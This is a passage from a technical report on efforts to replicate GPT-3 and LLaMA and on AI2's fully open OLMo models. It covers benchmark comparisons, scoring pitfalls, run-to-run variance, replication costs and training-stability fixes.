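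Davinci is also almost nine times larger, so the gap says little about how well EleutherAI followed OpenAI's method. A better comparison is with a GPT-3 model of 20 billion parameters, which OpenAI never trained but whose score a reader can estimate. If Curie has 6.7 billion parameters and Davinci 175 billion, as Black and colleagues assumed, then on a logarithmic scale 20 billion lies about a third of the way between them:

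48.6 + 0.34 × (54.0 − 48.6) ≈ 50.4

GPT-NeoX-20B scored 1.1 points less than this. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from HellaSwag and WSC, and on the other five tests the model is within about 0.6 points of the same kind of estimate. WSC has only 104 questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which for WSC is about 5 points, so the WSC result could easily be chance. The fault in merging the weights may also have lowered EleutherAI's figures. That leaves HellaSwag as the one clear weakness.

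On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, where guessing gets 25%, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 29.0% and Davinci 33.4%. The gap was 1.4 points in science and mathematics and 7.7 in the miscellaneous subjects. The technical text in the Pile may have helped GPT-NeoX-20B in science, but both models scored so close to chance there that the difference is hard to interpret.

### Differences that nobody predicted

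FairSeq-13B has a higher seven-test average than GPT-NeoX-20B. But in their paper, which used the unmerged weights, Black and colleagues compared the two models on 32 evaluations and found that GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 and worse on four, with the other six within the margin of error.

On HellaSwag, GPT-NeoX-20B scored four standard deviations below FairSeq-13B, with or without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J also scored clearly below the FairSeq model closest to it in size. EleutherAI's researchers first blamed the code and other non-prose text in the Pile. But their models beat the FairSeq models by about the same margin on LAMBADA, which also tests how well a model continues prose. They therefore called the HellaSwag result "largely inexplicable."

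The models also differed in how much they gained from worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, average accuracy rose by these amounts:

| Model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 5.3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 6.0 |
| FairSeq-6.7B | 0.5 |
| FairSeq-13B | 1.8 |

Black and colleagues suspected that the training data explained the gain from examples, since both of EleutherAI's models were trained on the Pile. The Pile includes Stack Exchange pages laid out as questions and answers, which resemble prompts with examples, but nobody tested this explanation by training a model without those pages. EleutherAI had no systematic results for GPT-3 with examples, but limited results from the knowledge test suggest that GPT-3 gained less from them. A comparison without examples therefore probably understates GPT-NeoX-20B's performance relative to GPT-3's.

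EleutherAI's models also beat GPT-3 and FairSeq at arithmetic, probably because the Pile contains more equations. The models may have partly memorized the answers. Other researchers found that GPT-J was more likely to get a sum right if it appeared often in the Pile. They could check this because the Pile was public, and nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-3.

### OPT-175B on OpenAI's tests

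Zhang and colleagues at Meta reused OpenAI's prompts and tried to recreate its test procedure for 16 tasks. They report that when the prompts included no worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the remaining three, the scores of both model families varied unpredictably with model size. They attribute this to small test sets. The smallest had 56 questions, so a single answer changed the score by 1.8 percentage points.

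Meta left two tasks, WIC and MultiRC, out of its averages. WIC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Every OPT model beat its GPT-3 counterpart on WIC, but OpenAI's published scores looked questionable for a test with only two possible answers. GPT-3 did better on MultiRC, a reading test, but Meta's team could not reproduce OpenAI's result when it ran Davinci through the paid interface. At least part of OPT's deficit on MultiRC must therefore come from the test procedure or from changes to Davinci, and the same could be true of smaller gaps on other tasks.

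The results with worked examples are less clear. The paper's text describes OPT's average as similar to GPT-3's, but the caption of the corresponding chart says OPT lags behind.

OPT and GPT-3 differed more in tests of offensive language. OPT was better at recognising hate speech. Given a few examples and a yes-or-no question, it scored 0.76 to Davinci's 0.35 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. OPT was also more likely to produce toxic text, and it preferred stereotyped sentences slightly more often on one of two bias tests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT's training data caused these differences. They also suggest that the hate-speech result may reflect safety controls OpenAI added to Davinci after 2020. If so, Meta was comparing OPT with a different system from the one in the GPT-3 paper.

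### Two scores for the same model

EleutherAI's scores for Curie can be compared with those OpenAI published for its 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Curie scored 69.5 on LAMBADA and 64.6 on WinoGrande, close to the published 70.3 and 64.5, which supports the inference that Curie is that size. On HellaSwag, however, Curie scored 54.8, well below the published 67.4.

If these are the same model, the 12.6-point difference probably comes from the scoring rule. A test program picks the HellaSwag ending to which the model gives the highest score, and there are two common ways to calculate it:

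log P(ending) or log P(ending) / length

Each additional word lowers an ending's total probability, so choosing the ending with the highest total favours short ones. Adjusting the probability for length corrects this. Both rules are reasonable, but a team that took one model's score from a paper and calculated the other's with code that used a different rule could find a large gap between identical models.

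GPT-J's scores show how much even smaller differences in testing can matter. EleutherAI published scores for the model in June 2021 and again in a February 2022 paper. Its LAMBADA score fell from 69.7 to 68.3 and its WinoGrande score from 65.3 to 64.0. Its HellaSwag score fell from 66.1 to 36.5, far more than the scoring rule can explain. The 36.5 is likely a mistake, because the same paper puts GPT-J only three standard deviations behind its FairSeq counterpart, or about 1.5 points on a test with some 10,000 questions.

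BLOOM raises a different problem because it was trained on many languages. According to *BLOOM*, English makes up 485 of the 1,610 gigabytes in its training collection. If the tokens followed the same proportions, BLOOM was trained on about 110 billion English tokens, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens that were mostly English. A lower English score than GPT-3's would therefore be weak evidence that BigScience's engineering was worse.

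Running every model through the same tests removes some of these problems. Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) defines 16 core scenarios and seven categories of metrics, and covers 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Measuring more than accuracy can expose differences like those between OPT and Davinci on offensive language. But using the same tests can't establish whether the Davinci that OpenAI sold was still the model in its paper. HELM also prioritizes covering different varieties of English, so a multilingual model probably gets little credit for its other languages.

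### How much identical training runs differ

Even an exact copy of OpenAI's method would not have reproduced GPT-3's scores exactly, because training depends on a random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training text. Different seeds produce different models, so a replication can't be expected to match GPT-3 more closely than two runs of OpenAI's method would match each other.

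To measure this variation, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five small EleutherAI models for *PolyPythias*, making ten runs per size with the originals. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across random seeds. The only two outliers were runs at 410 million parameters, which were also the only runs whose loss spiked during training.

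Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, where c is about 0.25, two models with that kappa agree on about 62% of questions. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore have nearly equal scores and still disagree on more than a third of the answers.

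*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives figures for a larger model (1.6 billion parameters). Its researchers ran the last tenth of training three times, each on a different set of text. The average score over ten tasks stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while scores on some individual tasks varied by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Fully separate runs would probably have differed more, because these three shared the first 90% of their training.

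Repeating whole training runs soon requires a lot of compute. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds, each on about 205 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the ten runs took 8.6 × 10²² operations, about 1.5 times as many as training GPT-NeoX-20B took. Ten GPT-3 training runs would take more than 3 × 10²⁴.

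Results also vary between runs of fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this variation was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Tests in which a model writes out its answers add further noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed used in testing changed. This testing noise mostly doesn't affect the multiple-choice comparisons with GPT-3, which score fixed answers.

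If the small models are representative, the seed alone therefore probably doesn't explain a 2% deficit on an average of 14 tasks. OPT may be an exception because its loss diverged repeatedly, and in PolyPythias the runs with loss spikes were the ones with unusual scores. A second OPT run might have scored noticeably higher or lower.

### Cottier's verdict on OPT, and his second thoughts

In 2022, Ben Cottier tried to determine which groups had replicated GPT-3 in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted around 30 experts. For his database, he defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense language model trained with about as much computation as GPT-3 or more. In practice he set the minimum at 10²³ operations, which excluded GPT-NeoX-20B.

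His stricter definition of a replication required a team to train a model from scratch with an identical architecture and get within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. He found two explicit attempts, by EleutherAI and Meta, and counted only Meta's as a success. Meta's model, OPT, averaged about 2% below GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks, so it just qualified.

The threshold is a weak basis for that verdict. Cottier called it somewhat arbitrary and said he had chosen it partly because Meta itself described OPT as comparable to GPT-3, so the standard depended partly on the case he was judging. OPT also failed a strict reading of the identical-architecture requirement, because its activation function differed from GPT-3's.

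After Cottier published his study, readers objected that people who used OPT often found it much worse than GPT-3, and some found it worse even than GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier replied that if he were starting again, he would probably not count OPT as a successful replication. That would leave his study with no successful replication of GPT-3. He had held the report back for several months and paid less attention to new evidence while he did.

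The complaints came from conversations, blogs and social media, not from a controlled test. One reader pointed out that GPT-3 in 2022 was very different from GPT-3 in 2020. Cottier thought this mattered little, because Meta had compared OPT mainly with the scores in OpenAI's original paper. That is a good reason to trust the benchmark comparison, but users were presumably comparing OPT with the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling at the time. OPT may well have been worse than the 2020 model too, but we can't tell by how much from users' impressions.

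### What held the rebuilders back

Cottier's estimates of resources don't depend on whether OPT counts as a success. The ranges in brackets are his 90% confidence intervals:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

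The final-run figure for OPT looks low. It roughly fits the 34 days the run would have taken without interruption, but at the hourly rate in Meta's logbook, the actual 63 days would have cost about $3.8 million, well above the upper end of his range.

By Cottier's count, 23 months passed between GPT-3's publication and OPT's. He thought the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. He estimated that an average project of this kind spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. He also thought money could partly replace skill. With about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, but with $10 million, four people with two years of combined experience might have managed it, because they could afford more failed runs.

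Missing documentation mattered less in Cottier's account. Rethink Priorities puts the value of a full list of training settings at 8% of the total computing cost of a replication, with a range of 1% to 20%. Cottier estimated that the lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months but OPT by only two weeks, since Meta had more experience and resources. The lack of a ready dataset delayed EleutherAI by about another month, bringing the total delay for GPT-NeoX-20B to about a quarter of the project's thirteen months. These are informed guesses, and Cottier warns that many of his figures could be wrong by a large factor.

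The leading laboratories lacked only the knowledge that a model like GPT-3 was worth building. DeepMind already had the staff and machines, and seven months after OpenAI's paper appeared it produced Gopher, which Cottier judged better than GPT-3.

By the time Meta released OPT, there was also a cheaper way to reach GPT-3's level. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in March 2022 predicts a model's loss L from its parameters N and training tokens D:

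L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives a loss of about 2.00. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters would reach the same loss after 1.17 trillion tokens, using a third of the computation. The smaller model's scores on particular tests could still differ from GPT-3's, since they also depend on the training text. But a team that wanted GPT-3's general level of performance no longer had any reason to copy its size.

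## Rebuilding LLaMA from its published recipe

In February 2023 Meta published LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could get the weights, but Meta released neither the training data nor the training code. By early June, two groups had each trained a 7-billion-parameter counterpart on the same public reconstruction of Meta's data.

### A fuller description than GPT-3's

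In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained small models on unusually large amounts of text so that the models would need little compute to run. Their smallest model processed a trillion tokens, although earlier scaling laws had suggested only 200 billion for a model of 10 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat the full-sized GPT-3 on most of their tests. LLaMA also takes relatively little compute to replicate. The smallest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took 4.0 × 10²² operations to train by the 6ND rule, about an eighth of GPT-3's total.

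The LLaMA paper is about as informative as the GPT-3 paper on architecture and training settings, but it's more useful on data. OpenAI drew 38% of its mix from WebText and two unspecified book collections, so nobody outside the company could assemble the same text. Meta used only sources that anyone could download at the time. Having LLaMA's weights also helped, because a rebuilding team could run the same test program on LLaMA and its own model, whereas EleutherAI had to test GPT-3 through a paid interface.

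### Filling the gaps in the data description

Together, a US company that sells computing for AI, released the RedPajama dataset on 17 April 2023, less than two months after LLaMA's release. Willison wrote at the time that its partners included ETH Zurich, Stanford research groups and the Mila institute in Quebec. Meta's paper had described each of LLaMA's seven data sources in about a paragraph. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, list six questions that those paragraphs left open and explain how the team answered them.

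Three of the six concern Common Crawl, which supplied two-thirds of LLaMA's training text. Meta used five web snapshots from between 2017 and 2020 but did not say which ones. The RedPajama team used one snapshot per year from 2019 to 2023, so three of its five fall outside Meta's range. Weber and colleagues don't explain the choice. If the five contributed equally, pages collected after 2020 make up over 40% of the RedPajama dataset.

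Meta had also trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random web pages, and discarded pages that didn't look like references. The paper doesn't give the classifier's design, training examples or cut-off score. The RedPajama team extracted 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages and trained a simple classifier on the individual words in them. It then set the cut-off at 0.25, which left roughly as much text as Meta had reported. The two classifiers may still have kept different kinds of pages.

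Before this step, both teams ran a public program called CCNet, which sorts pages into three grades by how closely their language resembles Wikipedia's. Meta did not say which grades it kept. The RedPajama team kept the upper two. This choice is missing from the list of six, so even a careful count of undisclosed details can be too low.

For computer code, Meta mentioned filters based on line length or the proportion of letters and digits, but gave no limits. The RedPajama team removed files that had any line over 1,000 characters, an average line length over 100 characters, or letters and digits making up less than a quarter of the text. It also allowed only certain file types. The team still had to decide which edition of Wikipedia to use and how to find duplicate books. It used the latest Wikipedia, from March 2023, although Meta had used editions from the previous summer. It included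 Books3, the book collection from the Pile, but later withdrew it over copyright.

The LLaMA paper gives each source's share of the training text and how often a 1.4-trillion-token run passed through it. A reader can therefore estimate how large each source was and compare it with RedPajama:

size of source = share × 1.4 trillion / passes

| Source | LLaMA, billion tokens (calculated) | RedPajama, billion tokens |
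|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 853 | 878 |
| C4 | 198 | 175 |
| GitHub | 98 | 59 |
| ArXiv preprints | 33 | 28 |
| Books | 28 | 26 |
| Stack Exchange | 27 | 20 |
| Wikipedia | 26 | 24 |
| Total | 1,263 | 1,210 |

LLaMA and RedPajama both used C4, a ready-made public dataset, but their token counts for it differ by 12%, probably because they used different tokenizers. That perhaps also explains most of the other small differences. RedPajama's GitHub portion is 40% smaller than LLaMA's, which may be due to stricter filters or to a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for code.

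### RedPajama-INCITE on an older supercomputer

The project trained its own models, RedPajama-INCITE, on the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. EleutherAI and two partners had won the computing time in autumn 2022, before Meta published LLaMA. No current version of PyTorch was available prebuilt for Summit's IBM processors, so the team had to compile one itself. Quentin Anthony, who had helped build GPT-NeoX-20B, adapted EleutherAI's training code to Summit.

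The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 3,072 V100 GPUs. Each copy of the model was split across 24 GPUs, using twelve-way pipeline and two-way tensor parallelism, so 128 copies shared each batch of 4 million tokens. If the sequences were 2,048 tokens long, each copy received about 16 sequences per step. Under the simplest schedule, a twelve-stage pipeline would then be idle for at least 11/16 as long as it spent computing. Adding more GPUs would have required larger batches, which the team expected to harm training.

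The run used a lot of machine time. Together's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) is dated 24 April, and its *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023) reports the same run at 800 billion tokens on 5 May. At that pace, training on a trillion tokens would take about a month and use roughly 2.2 million GPU-hours. By Meta's figures, its 65-billion-parameter model took only about 1.0 million GPU-hours to train, but on A100s, which have two and a half times the V100's peak speed.

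Together gave RedPajama-INCITE the architecture of Pythia-7B instead of LLaMA's, and used Pythia's tokenizer too, because it first wanted to know whether its data was better than the Pile. Pythia-7B is an EleutherAI model trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile. After the same number of tokens, the two models scored about equally on HELM, Stanford's collection of tests. That comparison probably understates the value of the new data, because RedPajama-INCITE's learning rate was still high at that point and models usually improve as the rate falls.

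The finished model averaged 43.1 on HELM, compared with 47.2 for LLaMA-7B. It trailed LLaMA by an average of 9.8 points on the four tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, and by 2.2 points on the other twelve. Two tests of ranking search results account for over 40% of the total gap. Weber and colleagues report that the model lagged only on the probability tests and did comparably well when it had to write answers. This is a fair description of its results against Falcon-7B, another open-weight model, but not against LLaMA.

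LLaMA probably did better than RedPajama-INCITE on a separate set of eight tests, although Weber and colleagues report a tie at an average of 68.8. They give LLaMA 52.5 on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. That score was probably adjusted for answer length, while RedPajama-INCITE's 69.2 is labelled as unadjusted. The OpenLLaMA project measured LLaMA at 52 with the adjustment and 68 without it. With 68 in place of 52.5, LLaMA would lead by about two points.

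Together's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) attributes the model's gap with LLaMA partly to FP16 precision, which had troubled BigScience and which Summit's V100s required. The team trained the model at a learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with LLaMA's 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, and says FP16 ruled out a higher one. That may be true, but the learning rates for the RedPajama models could also have come from GPT-3's older recipe. OpenAI had published the same 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for its 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and RedPajama's 3-billion-parameter model also used the rate of its GPT-3 counterpart. Weber and colleagues name differences in the training data as a second likely cause of the gap.

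### OpenLLaMA

Two researchers at Berkeley, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, used the RedPajama data to train models that followed LLaMA's design more closely. On 3 May, Willison (2023) noted their first preview, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. According to openlm-research's *OpenLLaMA* (2023), they finished training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens by 7 June. A 13-billion-parameter model followed on 15 June, with computing power from Stability AI.

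Google lent them TPU v4 chips through its research programme, and Google engineers helped them speed up the code. Each chip processed more than 2,200 tokens a second for the 7-billion-parameter model, so a trillion tokens took at most about 126,000 chip-hours, not counting interruptions. That is less than a tenth of the estimate for Summit. The pair also thanked Gautier Izacard, one of LLaMA's authors, for discussions and feedback, which can supply details that a paper leaves out.

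Geng and Liu wrote that the dataset was the only difference between their training setup and Meta's, but they had also made their own tokenizer, and it caused two problems. The first version of the tokenizer lost line breaks. Users of the early previews noticed, and on 15 May the pair announced that they had retrained the tokenizer and restarted the model's training from scratch.

The second version still merged consecutive spaces into one. In Python, the number of spaces at the start of a line determines which block of the program the line belongs to, so a model trained without this information can't learn to write working code. Geng and Liu warned against using these models for programming. The LLaMA paper describes how Meta's tokenizer handles digits and unknown characters but doesn't mention spaces or line breaks. In July, Geng and Liu released a second 7-billion-parameter model that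 didn't merge spaces, but they had also changed much of its training data.

The fault doesn't show in the main comparison because none of the tests required the models to write code. OpenLLaMA-7B and LLaMA-7B both averaged 55% over 21 results, and the two 13-billion-parameter models both averaged 57%. An earlier edition of openlm-research's *OpenLLaMA* had put OpenLLaMA-7B ahead of LLaMA-7B, 55% to 53%. The figures that edition gave for BoolQ, a reading test, were the ones the later edition lists under HellaSwag, so at least part of the lead came from a copying error. In the corrected results, OpenLLaMA-7B is behind on 12 of the 21, and its largest lead is 16 points, on the length-adjusted version of ARC-easy. Geng and Liu left out two tests on which their model did suspiciously well, because the training data may have contained the answers.

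### Comparing the two rebuilds

Both teams published results for five of the same tests, scored by the same rules. The figures are percentages:

| Test | LLaMA-7B, tested by Weber and colleagues | RedPajama-INCITE-7B | LLaMA-7B, tested by openlm-research | OpenLLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge | 41.5 | 39.3 | 41 | 38 |
| BoolQ | 73.2 | 70.7 | 75 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 70.4 | 73 | 72 |
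| PIQA | 78.1 | 77.4 | 78 | 77 |
| WinoGrande | 70.4 | 64.2 | 68 | 67 |
| Average | 67.9 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 65.0 |

In tests by each rebuild's own makers, RedPajama-INCITE scored 3.5 points below LLaMA and OpenLLaMA scored 2.0 points below it. OpenLLaMA's score is only 0.6 points higher than RedPajama-INCITE's, which is less than the 0.9 points between the two teams' results for LLaMA itself. These tests therefore can't show which rebuild is better.

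Any advantage of OpenLLaMA over RedPajama-INCITE can't confidently be attributed to the latter's use of FP16. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and processed a trillion tokens of RedPajama, but they differed in architecture, tokenizer, learning rate, training code and hardware. Geng and Liu also don't state which number format they used, though TPUs normally train in BF16. The small gap suggests that FP16 didn't lower RedPajama-INCITE's scores much on these five tests, unless something else about the model made up for it.

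OpenLLaMA could hardly have come within two points of LLaMA if RedPajama had been a poor substitute for Meta's text. The remaining deficit could come from the data, since both rebuilds share it, but a different tokenizer or random seed could also have contributed. *Towards Fully Transparent Open-Source LLMs* (2023) notes that models trained on open copies of LLaMA's data did not fully match LLaMA's scores, and suggests that Meta may have used further data processing or training procedures.

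Isolating the effect of the number format would require training RedPajama-INCITE again in BF16, first at the old learning rate and then at LLaMA's. In June 2023, Together announced a new run at higher precision, but the later experiments in Weber and colleagues' paper use a different dataset and models of at most 1.6 billion parameters.

### Whether the description saved time

The LLaMA rebuilds were finished less than four months after Meta published its paper. After the GPT-3 paper, EleutherAI needed about a year to roughly match a GPT-3 model of similar size with GPT-J, and Meta needed 23 months to rebuild the largest GPT-3 model. Much of that difference came from advantages unrelated to documentation. By 2023 the rebuilders could use training code that was already tested, and the Summit team already had its computing grant. They also knew from LLaMA that a small model trained on a trillion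 tokens would perform well.

The published recipe most clearly saved work on the data. EleutherAI had to design the Pile first, whereas the RedPajama team had a list of public sources with their proportions. Several of those sources, including C4, were available in finished form. The team released its dataset in under two months, and 16 days later Geng and Liu had trained a model on 200 billion tokens of it.

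## OLMo and other runs published in full

The teams that rebuilt LLaMA had to guess which web pages Meta had used and how it had filtered them. AI2 has tried to remove this guesswork by making its own OLMo models fully open, so outsiders with enough GPUs could attempt to repeat the training exactly.

AI2 chooses OLMo's architecture and data itself rather than replicating a particular model, and aims to match the best open-weight models of similar size, mainly Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the team, argues that fully open models have to compete with current models, and that matching those from 6 to 12 months earlier is not enough. AI2's records therefore help show how much a team still has to work out when the general method is well known but competitors keep the details private, which is a slightly different question from the one the earlier cases address.

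### From OLMo to OLMo 2

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, compared three rounds of OLMo models with open-weight models on ten tests. Computation is in units of 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule:

| Model | Training tokens | Computation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, February 2024 | about 2.4 trillion (calculated) | 1.0 | 38.3 |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | about 2.4 trillion (calculated) | 1.0 | 50.7 |
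| OLMo 2 7B, November 2024 | 4.05 trillion | 1.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion (calculated) | 7.2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B, March 2025 | 6.6 trillion | 13 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | up to 18 trillion | 35 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 trillion (calculated) | 64 | 75.5 |

The first OLMo was completely documented but weak. It got 28.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Two months later AI2 released a new version that had used about the same amount of computation and got 54.3%. AI2 credits better choices about which text to train on and when to introduce it. OLMo 2 then slightly outscored Llama 3.1 8B with a quarter of the computation. The larger OLMo 2 came within 1.6 points of Qwen 2.5 32B with less than 40% of the computation. (Walsh and colleagues also give Qwen's computation as 16, but that is the figure for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The token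 count supports 35.)

The OLMo 2 paper has 42 authors, 18 of whom worked on the base models, the versions that have only been through pretraining. Four more maintained AI2's own computing clusters. The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors and marks 30 as core contributors. These are paid researchers with steady access to machines, unlike EleutherAI's volunteers. In August 2025 AI2 received $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia towards a national system of fully open AI.

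### What caused the loss spikes

AI2 could not simply have made the April 2024 model larger. During training, its loss sometimes jumped. Its gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, jumped more often and gradually rose. A jump in the gradient norm often came just before a jump in the loss, and larger models had more of these jumps. Walsh and colleagues expected these problems to make training diverge at a larger scale.

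Meta had faced similar trouble with OPT but lacked the resources to repeat a run with one setting changed. AI2 tested its fixes separately in short runs. It compared the runs using a "spike score", the percentage of values in a curve that lie at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 values.

The researchers first looked at the training batches in which the spikes occurred. Many contained long passages in which the same few tokens repeated over and over, though a passage could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not another. They removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times, and set the training code to ignore any such passages that remained. This eliminated many of the gradient spikes but did not stop the slow growth of the gradient norm.

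The second cause was the initialization. The old code had drawn the starting weights from distributions with these standard deviations, where d is the layer width and ℓ the number of the layer:

σ = 1/√d for weights that take a layer's input

σ = 1/√(2dℓ) for weights that produce its output

With a width of 4,096, the first rule gives about 0.016, and the second gives about 0.002 in the last of the 7-billion-parameter model's 32 layers. OLMo 2 instead uses 0.02 for every weight.

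Walsh and colleagues checked the change before training anything. They passed 50 documents through untrained networks and compared the size of the signal at the first layer, ‖v‖, with its size at the last, ‖v′‖:

λ = log(‖v′‖/‖v‖) / number of layers

A λ of zero means the signal neither grows nor fades through the network. The new initialization brought λ closer to zero for both activations and gradients at every width the team tried. The team then made a test run spike quickly, mainly by shortening the learning-rate warm-up. The new initialization removed the loss spikes in that run and reduced the gradient's spike score from 0.40 to 0.03. The model learned slightly more slowly, but the team made up for this with other settings.

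BigScience had blamed the same value, 0.02, for the early failures of its 104-billion-parameter trial. The two findings are compatible because the value's effect grows with layer width. At a width of 4,096, a layer's outputs start at about 1.3 times the size of its inputs, but the trial's layers were almost three times as wide. OLMo 2 also rescales the outputs of its attention and feed-forward steps, so their initial size matters less. A team that copied the number from either project without the rest of the design could have made its own model less stable.

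### Smaller fixes and their effects

That rescaling was another of the fixes. The April model normalized the input to each step, and OLMo 2 normalizes the output. With x as the input to the attention step, the formula changed from

x + Attention(Norm(x)) to x + Norm(Attention(x))

OLMo 2 also normalizes the query and key vectors before attention compares them, which keeps their products from becoming too large. Neither change helped much alone, but together they lowered the gradient's spike score from 0.108 to 0.069. Using a different type of normalization made no measurable difference.

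Weight decay had made the embeddings very small. This produced large gradients in the first layers, because the gradient that passes back through a normalization is inversely proportional to the size of its input. Exempting the embeddings from weight decay reduced the spike score from 0.16 to 0.092. These tests had different baselines, so the reductions can't be added up or used to rank the fixes.

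The team also changed a constant in Adam, the optimizer. In simplified form, Adam's update is

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of a parameter's gradients, v is the same for their squares, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. When the gradients are tiny, an ε that is too large makes the updates too small. AI2 lowered it from 10⁻⁵, the default in some popular training code, to 10⁻⁸. The gradient norm then settled sooner and stayed lower. A team that had never looked at the default would have had little reason to suspect it.

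The last fix, z-loss, adds a penalty to the loss when the numbers behind the model's final probabilities grow too large. AI2 had two programs that computed it, one from a widely used library and one of its own. They calculated the same penalty but slightly different gradients, probably because of rounding, and the training curves drifted apart. Walsh and colleagues found no effect on the model's performance, but they still discarded and retrained the part of the run that had used a different program from the rest.

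Even this unusually open account contains contradictions. The paper gives the weight of the z-loss penalty as 10⁻⁵ in one place and 10⁻⁴ in another. It also gives two formulas for a layer. In one, the feed-forward step takes the output of attention as its input, and in the other it takes the layer's original input. The second formula would describe a different network, closer to GPT-J's parallel design. EleutherAI's paper on GPT-NeoX-20B had similar mistakes. In both cases, readers can find the right version in the released code, which they couldn't do with GPT-3.

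### A setting that mattered less than expected

AI2 initially took the learning rate for its 7-billion-parameter model, 3 × 10⁻⁴, from Meta's Llama 3 paper, then tried higher rates. The highest, 30 × 10⁻⁴, was unstable from the start. Rates two to four times Meta's worked, and the loss fell faster with them at first, but Meta's rate eventually gave a lower loss. For the two lowest rates, the crossover came only after more than 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have made the higher rate look better.

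The choice of learning rate mattered very little. When the researchers reduced the rate to zero at the end of training, all the stable runs finished with almost the same loss. After 2 trillion tokens and a final stage on better text, models trained at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴ averaged 73.8 and 73.9 on nine tests. On a mathematics test outside that set, the model trained at the higher rate scored 2.8 points more.

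AI2's finding that final scores barely depend on the learning rate weakens Together's claim that FP16 held RedPajama-INCITE back by forcing a lower rate. If the finding applies to RedPajama-INCITE, the lower rate alone probably lowered its scores only a little. However, RedPajama-INCITE's rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ was below the range AI2 tested, and OLMo 2's stability fixes may partly explain why the rate mattered so little in AI2's tests.

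The text used at the end of training mattered far more. After the main phase, AI2 trains its models on a smaller, carefully selected set of text while the learning rate falls to zero, a stage it calls mid-training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team ran this stage three times, each on 50 billion tokens in a different order, and averaged the three sets of weights. The model's average score rose from 53.0 to 62.9, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 24.1 to 67.5. The three runs together used less than 4% of the model's training tokens. An outsider who knew the architecture, the settings and the main dataset but not this last stage would have built a model with an average score about ten points lower.

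### Where AI-written text comes in

Much of the mathematics in that last stage came from other AI models. The mid-training collection includes 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, about 99% of them from four sources that Walsh and colleagues label as synthetic. The largest source, TinyGSM-MIND, has 6.5 billion tokens, and synthetic textbooks and similar material add another 3.9 billion.

The GSM8K gain can't all be due to synthetic text. In an earlier experiment, AI2 used a preliminary mixture with mathematics from existing collections, such as web pages, and the score on 200 GSM8K problems rose from 28.5 to 52.0. Adding instructions and answers instead of mathematics brought it to 46.0. The final mixture did better, but Walsh and colleagues had changed more than the share of synthetic text.

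AI models also helped decide which human-written text to keep. For mid-training, AI2 used a filter that scores web pages by how educational they are. Its makers had trained it on more than 400,000 pages graded by Llama 3 70B. AI2 kept pages that scored at least 2 out of 5, about a fifth of the web text, if they also passed a second filter. The later training on instructions used preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers written by AI models.

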